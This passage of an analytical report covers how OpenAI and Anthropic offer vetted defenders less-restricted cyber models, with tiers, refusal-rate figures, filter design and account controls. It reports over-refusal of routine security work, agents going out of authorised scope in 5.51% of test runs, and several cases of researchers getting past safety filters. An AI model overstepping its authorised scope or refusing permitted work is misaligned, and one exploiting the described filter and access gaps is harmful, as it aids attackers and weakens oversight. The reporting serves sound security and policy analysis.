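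GPT-5.4-Cyber followed on 14 April. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 further so that it would refuse fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code, as malware analysts often must. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the ordinary programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, and they had to give further proof that they were defenders. Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI listed some of the programme's first participants, including large banks and security companies. It had also given GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards.

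OpenAI's April announcement does not list what GPT-5.4-Cyber would still refuse. But OpenAI warned that it might restrict zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of a customer's conversations. It said it might also restrict use through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is asking and why.

On 7 May, OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes what each access level allowed. For verified members using the ordinary GPT-5.5, the filter would permit most defensive work, including malware analysis, reverse engineering and checking that a patch works, but would still block credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for members whose authorised work went further,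 such as red teams and penetration testers, and OpenAI checked them more strictly.

OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, still to a limited group. By then it had named its security work Daybreak. As it explained in *Daybreak* (2026), it also began letting security companies build GPT-5.5, with the looser filter, into the products they sell. Their customers would benefit from the model without direct access to it.

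On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, both open to approved individuals and organisations. Daybreak Blue provides general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's strongest at the time. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports the change alongside complaints from many defenders about high refusal rates across the leading models.

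Blue seems to go further than the May arrangement. In May, OpenAI loosened the filter for verified members but kept it for the worst requests. It now says that Blue access "removes those guardrails", but the same announcement describes Blue as having safeguards tailored to defensive work, so some screening may remain. Any refusal has to come from the model itself when the filter no longer blocks a request, and OpenAI says that Sol still refuses some highly dual-use requests, such as penetration testing of live systems.

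### A test exploit, then a live system

OpenAI's May announcement shows how the answers to two requests differ by access level. The first request is for a working exploit for a publicly known vulnerability, to help a defender check whether a fix worked. For an ordinary user of GPT-5.5, either the filter flags the conversation and directs the user to Trusted Access, or the model declines and offers safer substitutes, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified member, the same model built the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

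The second request was to run the exploit against a live system. GPT-5.5 declined, even for the verified member, and offered to help them check which of their own systems were exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack the named target and successfully tested it on the local test server.

OpenAI picked these examples to advertise the difference, but they help show that the boundary falls between having an exploit and using it on somebody's machine. That is close to the point where, according to Linder and colleagues, the model has left an attacker with little to do.

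The request that GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted does not identify the target's owner. OpenAI would have required a real customer to agree, as a condition of access, to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. But customers agree to this once for the whole account, not for each target. If a tester mistypes an address, or a criminal has taken over the tester's account, nothing in the request would reveal the problem.

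OpenAI seems to be aware of the gap. In May, it wrote that responsible expansion would require more confidence about which systems users were targeting and whether the work was authorised. In June, it said it would work with business customers to give its safeguards identifiers for the systems each customer runs or protects. A safeguard could then check whether a request's target is on the customer's list, though someone would have to keep the list up to date.

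### Where the riskiest requests stop

OpenAI made a test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate to show how much less GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses. It measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several exploits, bypassing a login or gaining more control over a machine than its owner allows. OpenAI published four results.

| Model and access | System-level filter | Requests completed |
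|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default access | On | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Not stated | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Not stated | 95.0% |

The first two rows use the same model, so they isolate the effect of the filter. Switching the filter off raised the completion rate by only 0.5 percentage points. Sol still failed to complete 98% of requests without the filter, so those refusals must have come from its training. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain them, since Sol does well on OpenAI's tests of exploit writing. Replacing Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber raised the completion rate by another 93 percentage points.

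An example that OpenAI published with the figures fits this reading. The request is for a tool that bypasses an operating system's protections to extract private data from a browser. Sol refused in nearly the same words with the filter on and with Blue access, and both refusals read like ordinary model replies. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

The filter might still have blocked nearly all of those requests if the model had been willing to answer them, since removing one safeguard changes little when the other blocks the same requests. CyberDualEval has the opposite limitation, because the vendors' filters may have hidden refusals that the models would have made themselves. OpenAI's figures show that one model refuses almost all of the riskiest requests even with the filter off.

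Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. If Google has also trained that model to refuse exploit work, its customers' riskiest requests may still fail, as they do for Blue users. Instead of supplying a separate model, a vendor might train a single one whose refusals depend on who is asking. OpenAI has done this with GPT-6 Astra, which can refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk.

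The filter is still useful for public access, even though the first two rows differ only slightly. The request OpenAI published is blunt, but a determined attacker will reword or split up a request until the model accepts it, and the filter then gives OpenAI a second chance to notice. Blue removes that second chance, which is a good reason to find out who the users are before giving them access.

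GPT-5.5-Cyber's 57.3% is surprisingly low for a model that OpenAI trained to be permissive and gave only to people it had vetted. Security researchers had complained to OpenAI about its persistent refusals. Refusals affect red-team agents most, because they may need many answers in a row. If each answer were independent of the last, GPT-5.5-Cyber would get through ten of these requests without a refusal about once in 260 attempts, and GPT-5.6-Cyber would do so about 60% of the time. In practice, an agent that accepts the first step of a job is probably more likely to accept the next.

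### What the completion rate leaves out

The test covers very little of what Blue is for. OpenAI recommends Blue for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches, but it designed the test around more aggressive work. The 2.0% therefore doesn't show how much Blue helps an ordinary defender. OpenAI's announcement gives no completion rate for ordinary defensive tasks, with or without the filter. It doesn't report, for instance, how often Sol will read a log full of attack commands once the filter is off, which Hugging Face's investigators would have wanted to know.

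OpenAI also doesn't say how many requests the test contains or how it chose them. If there were only 200, default access and Blue would differ by a single answer. The choice of requests matters more, because if OpenAI had collected requests it already knew Sol would refuse, that selection would explain a score near zero.

Sol's refusals may depend heavily on the setting. In ExploitBench, another test OpenAI ran, an agent has to turn a vulnerability in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, into a full exploit. Sol with Blue access came first under the standard conditions, even though it refused almost every request in a different test with the same access. Its training may leave room for exploit work inside a contained test environment, but OpenAI does not discuss the discrepancy. Either way, the 2.0% does not measure the share of all exploit development that Sol will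 help with.

The 95.0% completion rate, like a low false refusal rate, means little unless readers also know how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests that it should refuse from anyone. OpenAI's August announcement doesn't give that figure. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, among other things, but the browser tool that GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write in August could help an intruder get into the owner's accounts. This isn't necessarily a failure, since a red team may have a legitimate use for such a tool, but it is unclear what OpenAI still blocks for Red customers.

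### Permissiveness and skill

A model can become more permissive without becoming more skilled. If OpenAI only reduces a model's refusals, someone misusing the model gets help that the original could have given but refused to. Also training the model to write better exploits increases how much it could help an attacker.

OpenAI said that it had "primarily trained" the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every security test. It trained the June version for skill as well. OpenAI reported that this version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On SEC-bench Pro, where agents look for vulnerabilities in complex software and demonstrate them, the reported scores were 69.8% and 63.1% respectively.

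The largest gain was on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%, about one and a half times GPT-5.5's 25.95%. Some of that increase could come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill, but OpenAI does not say how many of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find zero-days (vulnerabilities that the software's makers don't yet know about) and to chain exploits together. It beat Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new vulnerabilities and judging their severity. Sol did better on a broader test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench when agents had the standard 300 turns, although OpenAI found that the gap narrowed at 600.

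The Next Web concluded from these results that the specialised model was better at the narrow offensive task but not always at the work around it. This is a disadvantage for defenders, because the people who repair a flaw depend on the report. A team could use GPT-5.6-Cyber to confirm that a vulnerability is exploitable and Sol to write it up, which may be part of why OpenAI recommends Blue to most customers.

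In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI judged the model better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. It gave this as a reason for broad access, because defenders could repair software before anyone attacked it, but warned that this opportunity might shrink as offensive abilities improved. Training a version of the model in exploit development reduces that defensive advantage, though only for the customers OpenAI admits. OpenAI still rated both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cybersecurity, below the top level, "Critical", in its Preparedness Framework for grading dangerous capabilities.

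### Vulnerabilities found and fixed

OpenAI supports its case for cyber-permissive models by citing the vulnerabilities they have found. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown vulnerabilities in V8 that an attacker could have combined. They reported the flaws to Google, which issued a fix. OpenAI says it also found at least five vulnerabilities in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in the kernel, or core, of another operating system. In August it was still working with the maintainers to disclose and fix these.

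Google's fix is good evidence that at least some of the findings were real and serious. It is harder to tell how much they depended on a permissive model, because OpenAI doesn't say how many Sol would have found in the same software. By June, according to OpenAI, the general model GPT-5.5 and a code-scanning tool called Codex Security had already helped defenders find vulnerabilities in Firefox, Safari, V8 and several operating systems. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of Codex Security's findings as fixed.

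A permissive model probably helps most after someone has found a possible flaw and needs an exploit to confirm it. The security company SpecterOps had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He added that fewer refusals let authorised researchers spend more time validating their findings. OpenAI chose to publish his comments, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but they describe the benefit Red is supposed to provide.

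OpenAI wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from discovery to patching, and that vulnerability reports do not protect anyone on their own. Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, who must now sift through thousands of reports, many of them false. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits therefore founded Patch the Planet, which pays experts to check findings and patches before passing them on. Its first five-day sprint found hundreds of issues for review and led to dozens of merged patches. By this standard, finding 400 kernel vulnerabilities helps users only once the fixes reach them. Until then, an attacker with a comparable model might find the same ones.

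### Controls on the account

Red removes most of the refusals, so OpenAI relies on controlling who uses the model. OpenAI asks applicants for additional identification and an account of their professional use, according to its *Request Daybreak Access*. An employee can begin a company's application for Blue, but an administrator must approve and submit it. Red needs a separate approval, as OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* explains. Members of both tiers also accept restrictions on what they may use the models for and make legal attestations, formal declarations that OpenAI can hold them to.

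OpenAI has tightened its login rules twice. From 1 June, individuals who used its most permissive models had to turn on protection against phishing, while organisations could instead attest that their own login system offered it. From 1 September, OpenAI required every individual account in Daybreak to use a hardware security key, a small device that the user must have when logging in, so that a stolen password is no longer enough.

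These measures do more against stolen accounts than against dishonest members. An approved tester who decides to attack a stranger can still log in with a hardware key. An attestation gives OpenAI grounds to act against that person afterwards, and monitoring may reveal the attack, though possibly not before it has done some damage. OpenAI says on the application form that it does not expect the measures to prevent all misuse.

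Monitoring is also why OpenAI is reluctant to offer permissive models with zero data retention, so defenders who want the fewest refusals may have to let OpenAI see more of their data than other customers do.

OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards add risk not only from misuse but also from misalignment, where an agent might do something harmful that nobody asked for. Identity checks cannot prevent such actions, and OpenAI advises customers to isolate their agents and have risky actions reviewed.

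### GPT-6 Cyber and a missing system card

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the same level as Astra. A small group of Red customers got it first, and OpenAI said the rest would get it over the following weeks. By default, customers can connect their own software to the model only from approved networks, which makes a stolen access key much less useful.

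OpenAI changed the tiers at the same time. It opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer, which implies that Red approval had not previously guaranteed access to the model. It also set up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure and offered more Blue users, including individual researchers, early access to Astra. Cost is another barrier for smaller defenders. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

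Shao reports that researchers used the new model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Riley adds that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has already fixed many of them. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That is more than five times as many as in a July study with Sol, but the underlying model had also changed, so the increase can't be attributed to the specialised training. In tests, Irregular found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to Astra, but stronger on long tasks with many steps.

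The clearest improvement is in staying within scope. OpenAI gave the models a difficult assignment and surrounded it with supporting services that were easy to break into but out of bounds. With no safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's observed rate fell to zero. Riley gives no rate for Sol, so we cannot tell whether the training that made GPT-5.6-Cyber permissive also made it more likely to go out of bounds. But OpenAI did get an agent that stays within its authorised scope without returning to a general assistant.

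OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, shows that the company published a system card for that model on the day of its release. In August, OpenAI promised a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber "at a later date", but it does not appear to have published one, even though every Red customer can now use the model. That card would be the natural place to report how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses prohibited requests. OpenAI seems to have published the 5.51% figure only as a comparison for GPT-6 Cyber, about three months after the first customers began using GPT-5.6-Cyber.

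## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: one model with two sets of safeguards

OpenAI trained separate models for the defenders it trusts most. Anthropic instead gives such defenders the same model it sells to the public, with some of the filters removed. It calls the public version Claude Fable and the defenders' version Claude Mythos. Both versions have the same training, so any difference in what they refuse comes from their safeguards.

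### From fifty partners to general release

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make it generally available. The model is general-purpose, and Anthropic attributes its security skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which selected organisations could use it. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them all up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

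Anthropic wanted to release models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and it planned to test these first on a less capable Opus model. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

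Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. To release the model quickly, it accepted filters that it knew were too broad. On launch day, Glasswing partners could upgrade to Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the security filters lifted. Anthropic planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology filters off and the security filters on.

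Anthropic kept this arrangement in November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again a single model. Security teams now apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program.

### What the partners found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's first update on the project, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

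Outsiders can't check most of these totals, because partners keep the details private until users have had time to install the fixes. Anthropic gave a fuller account of its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Open-source vulnerabilities, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| High or critical, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
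| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, and reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported and patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked findings were real, a high rate for an automated scan. More than a quarter of the checked findings were real but less serious than the model had estimated, so someone still had to check the severity before deciding what to fix first.

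The last row drew criticism. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 patches for 1,596 disclosures across all severities, or about 6%. That rate may be misleadingly low, because Anthropic had passed on 1,129 findings unchecked at the maintainers' request, and some may not have needed a patch.

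Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that its policy normally allows before disclosure, and some patches appear without a public notice. Many maintainers were also overwhelmed, and some had asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Anthropic also wrote that a serious bug takes two weeks on average to patch, which is hard to reconcile with 75 patches out of 530. If the average covers only bugs already patched, it leaves out those still waiting and makes patching look faster than it is.

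Companies repairing their own code did much better, using a public model. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't say how serious these were, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that once someone has found a flaw, having staff with the time and authority to change the code matters more than access to the least restricted model.

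### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic had announced a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence for each in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026).

The evidence on exploitation is strong. Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports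 significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws, because it knew of no public benchmark hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

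Results from curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But curl may have had few serious flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the main gains from Mythos Preview were probably fewer false positives and better judgement of severity.

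Those gains depend partly on the model's skill at exploitation, which lets it confirm its own findings. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that Anthony Grieco, Cisco's security chief, also valued the help with false positives. However, early adopters said in Axios's *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that such models still need skilled human work.

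If Epoch AI is right, a defender without Mythos can still find most flaws with an older model, but will take longer to work out which are real. Fable's filters are strictest on exploitation, the skill in which the underlying model is furthest ahead. The review has little bearing on incident response or malware analysis, because only one benchmark in the index is explicitly about defence.

### The fallback to a weaker model

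When someone sends Fable a security request, a first check screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public* explains that a classifier then makes the final decision on anything that check flags. If the classifier blocks the request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch.

Developers who build their own software on Fable have to handle refusals themselves. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, an Anthropic guide for developers, advises them to plan for refusals and for retrying on another model. A security agent that doesn't do this may stop at the first blocked request.

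Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal from Fable. That is true for many questions, but Opus 4.8 has its own filters. It refused most proofs of concept in CyberDualEval, even among the less dangerous ones, so some defenders will lose access to Fable and then get a refusal from the weaker Opus 4.8 too.

Opus 4.8 is also much worse at carrying out attacks, so Anthropic can use it as a safeguard. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete simulated attacks, it succeeded in 16.6% of runs, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5. The gap has probably widened since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, though the tasks may have changed. Most Claude applications still pass flagged security requests to Opus 4.8, so each new Mythos leaves honest Fable users further behind vetted users unless Anthropic also replaces the fallback.

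Users who do other work lose very little. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the fallback to Opus, arguing that without it the public would have had to use Opus all the time, because Anthropic was never going to offer everyone Mythos. This is a good defence of the design for most people, but it is less persuasive for a security analyst, who may be sent back to Opus for most of the working day.

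### Complaints about ordinary security work

Security researchers began complaining as soon as Fable 5 appeared. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote on X that it "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, told TechCrunch that asking the model to write secure code was enough to trigger the filter. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8. CSO suggested that, if wider testing confirmed this, the filter might be detecting the subject of a request rather than whether it was malicious.

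These are individual reports from the first days after launch, but Anthropic's description of the filter supports them. Anthropic wrote that the classifiers detect requests "related to cybersecurity", and later that they deliberately block ambiguous requests, including requests to find vulnerabilities. Much of the blocking that the researchers complained about was therefore intended.

Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users, and it promised to reduce false positives. The only figure it gave was that the fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correctly blocked requests, so it is an upper limit on total disruption, not a false-positive rate. It is also an average across all Fable users. If 2% of sessions were security work and the filter interrupted every one,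 the overall rate could still be below 5%.

Three days after Fable 5 became available, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend it until July. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could sometimes bypass the safeguards and get the model to identify vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced a new, stricter classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

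According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In the one case where Fable demonstrated an exploit, every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The stricter filter thus made ordinary work harder but kept little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. The filter was in use when Hugging Face's investigators were blocked in July.

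Anthropic has since loosened some of its filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that it reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in August. Anthropic has been less specific about security. It reports that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but here a false positive means a block that the classifier was not meant to make. In June, Anthropic had used the same term for harmless requests that it blocked deliberately. It also widened the margin of deliberate blocks for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at attack. Defenders could therefore have been interrupted as often as before, even though the filter made fewer mistakes.

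### What follows from sharing the training

Sharing a model makes its other behaviour simpler to test. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse, and found a low level, similar to Opus 4.8's. It expects Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. A separately trained model would need its own assessment.

The disadvantage is that one set of trained refusals has to suit two different groups. If Anthropic trained the model to refuse as much exploit work as GPT-5.6 Sol does, lifting the filters would do little for a red team. The less it trains the model to refuse, the more the public version depends on its filters.

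Anthropic seems to have chosen the second course. It says it trains the model to decline dangerous requests, but its test results suggest that the filters account for most of the difference between Fable and Mythos. With the filters on, Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks in Anthropic's tests, while Mythos 5 completed more than a third of its CyScenarioBench runs. These may not be the same tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Anthropic also found that the model itself rarely refused harmless prompts in general tests of its usage policy, which fits with the filters causing most over-refusal.

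Much therefore depends on how well the filters resist attack. An automated attacker that could start again whenever it was blocked succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, although most of the tasks were simple. The AI Security Institute got round the safeguards for single requests in a few hours. After about two days it had extended its method to some multi-step work but had not completed a long attack. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", because the ability to attack is still in the model.

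Anthropic also monitors how both versions are used. At launch, it required customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread across many requests. This applied to vetted defenders too, although they got fewer refusals. By November, some customers could use Fable 5.2 without this retention, and Anthropic was preparing a system to monitor conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure.

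Filters are also quick to change. Anthropic first opened source-code searches to everyone in July, with Claude Opus 5, whose safeguards otherwise matched Fable 5's. It continued to block searches of compiled programs, a method it says attackers use more often. This is a crude way to guess from a request whether the user is authorised, since people who have a program's source code are more likely to be responsible for it. It works poorly for open-source software, which anyone can read, and for malware, which analysts usually have only in compiled form.

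Opus 5 is also substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, although it is better than its predecessor at identifying them. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi says this weakness is partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. A developer can therefore make a model safer to offer widely by limiting its ability to attack, without changing what it refuses. Such a model suits a team that mainly reviews and repairs its own code, but a penetration tester would still need Mythos.

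Because Mythos needs no separate training, the number of defenders who can use it depends mostly on how many Anthropic is willing to admit. In June, about 200 organisations had access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

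## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: keeping offensive help with vetted users

To give more of the people who need Mythos access to it, Anthropic has to make sure that the help it gives defenders stays with them. Its Cyber Verification Program loosens the filters for approved users but doesn't change the model's training, so checks on people, accounts and outputs have to keep offensive help from reaching anyone else.

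### One level of access, then three

The programme began in April 2026 with a single level of access. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted the blocks on high-risk dual uses, such as building offensive tools, but not on prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.

With only one level of access, an analyst who wanted to reverse-engineer malware got the same permissions as a professional penetration tester. Anthropic couldn't require more proof from the testers without requiring it from the analysts too.

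On 6 October, Anthropic merged the programme with Project Glasswing and divided it into three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", so professionals who do more than review and patch code will often need to apply.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
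|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, assessing and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
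| Evidence | Proof of identity and a description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or firm | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a first answer | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Hugging Face's investigators would have needed only Defense Access. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure also need only this tier, because running a power grid, for example, doesn't in itself involve testing it with attacks. The former Glasswing members are moving into Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government. Applicants for either of the two higher tiers can use a lower tier they already qualify for while they wait.

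The line between Defense Access and Red Team Access is hard to draw. Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities and Red Team Access covers developing exploits, but a tester often has to exploit a flaw to confirm that it is real. Anthropic doesn't say in its programme rules where validation ends, so a defender who wants a working exploit to check a patch could fall under either.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable to its users), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Most of these are harms, whereas the earlier scheme gave ransomware code as an example of what it prohibited. The change may help red teams that imitate ransomware gangs, because they need the code but don't intend to extort anyone. But Anthropic may still block such code,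 because it presents the new list as incomplete and its general usage policy still applies. The ban on stated malicious intent will not catch attackers who hide their intent.

Approval changes nothing outside cybersecurity. A member with Specialized Access who asks about dangerous biology meets the same filters as anyone else.

### False identities

Offensive help could leave a defensive deployment in at least five ways. An attacker could join under a false identity, or steal a member's account or key. An employee of a member organisation could misuse the model. A security company could give its customers access to the model's abilities through a product, or someone could share the model's output with outsiders. Anthropic has published rules relevant to each of these.

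Individuals must prove their identity with a physical, government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Red Team applicants must provide more evidence. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services and two testers with recognised certificates. It also needs a client reference or a redacted contract or report from the past 12 months. These requirements would stop most people who invent a company to get access, but a patient, well-funded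 group could still meet them all by setting up a front company and doing some real testing.

Defense Access is easier to get. Anthropic checks who the applicant is but relies largely on the applicant's own description of the work. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes the eligible researchers as people with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but Anthropic doesn't list such a record among the things a Defense applicant must prepare. A criminal with a genuine passport and no public history of crime might therefore get in. The tier permits a narrower range of work, which limits the damage, although a criminal could still use much of what it permits. Anthropic also lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps dishonest applicants as well as honest ones whose paperwork was poor.

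### Stolen accounts and keys

Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic requires Defense members to replace their keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in a seven-day life will work for another three and a half days on average. That is much better than a key that never expires, but it is still longer than the two and a half days or so that the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent inside its systems.

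Anthropic also seems to regard seven days as too long. From 15 December, it will not let Defense members use static keys at all, and the two higher tiers must already have them turned off in its developer console. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives a temporary credential. Staff in the higher tiers also need a login method that resists phishing, so that a fake login page can't capture anything a thief could reuse. Defense members have until 15 December to adopt one.

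These rules protect less against an intruder who already controls a member's computer, because the member may be logged in there. For the higher tiers, Anthropic requires organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, which make such an intrusion harder to exploit. It requires malware protection on those devices only for Specialized Access.

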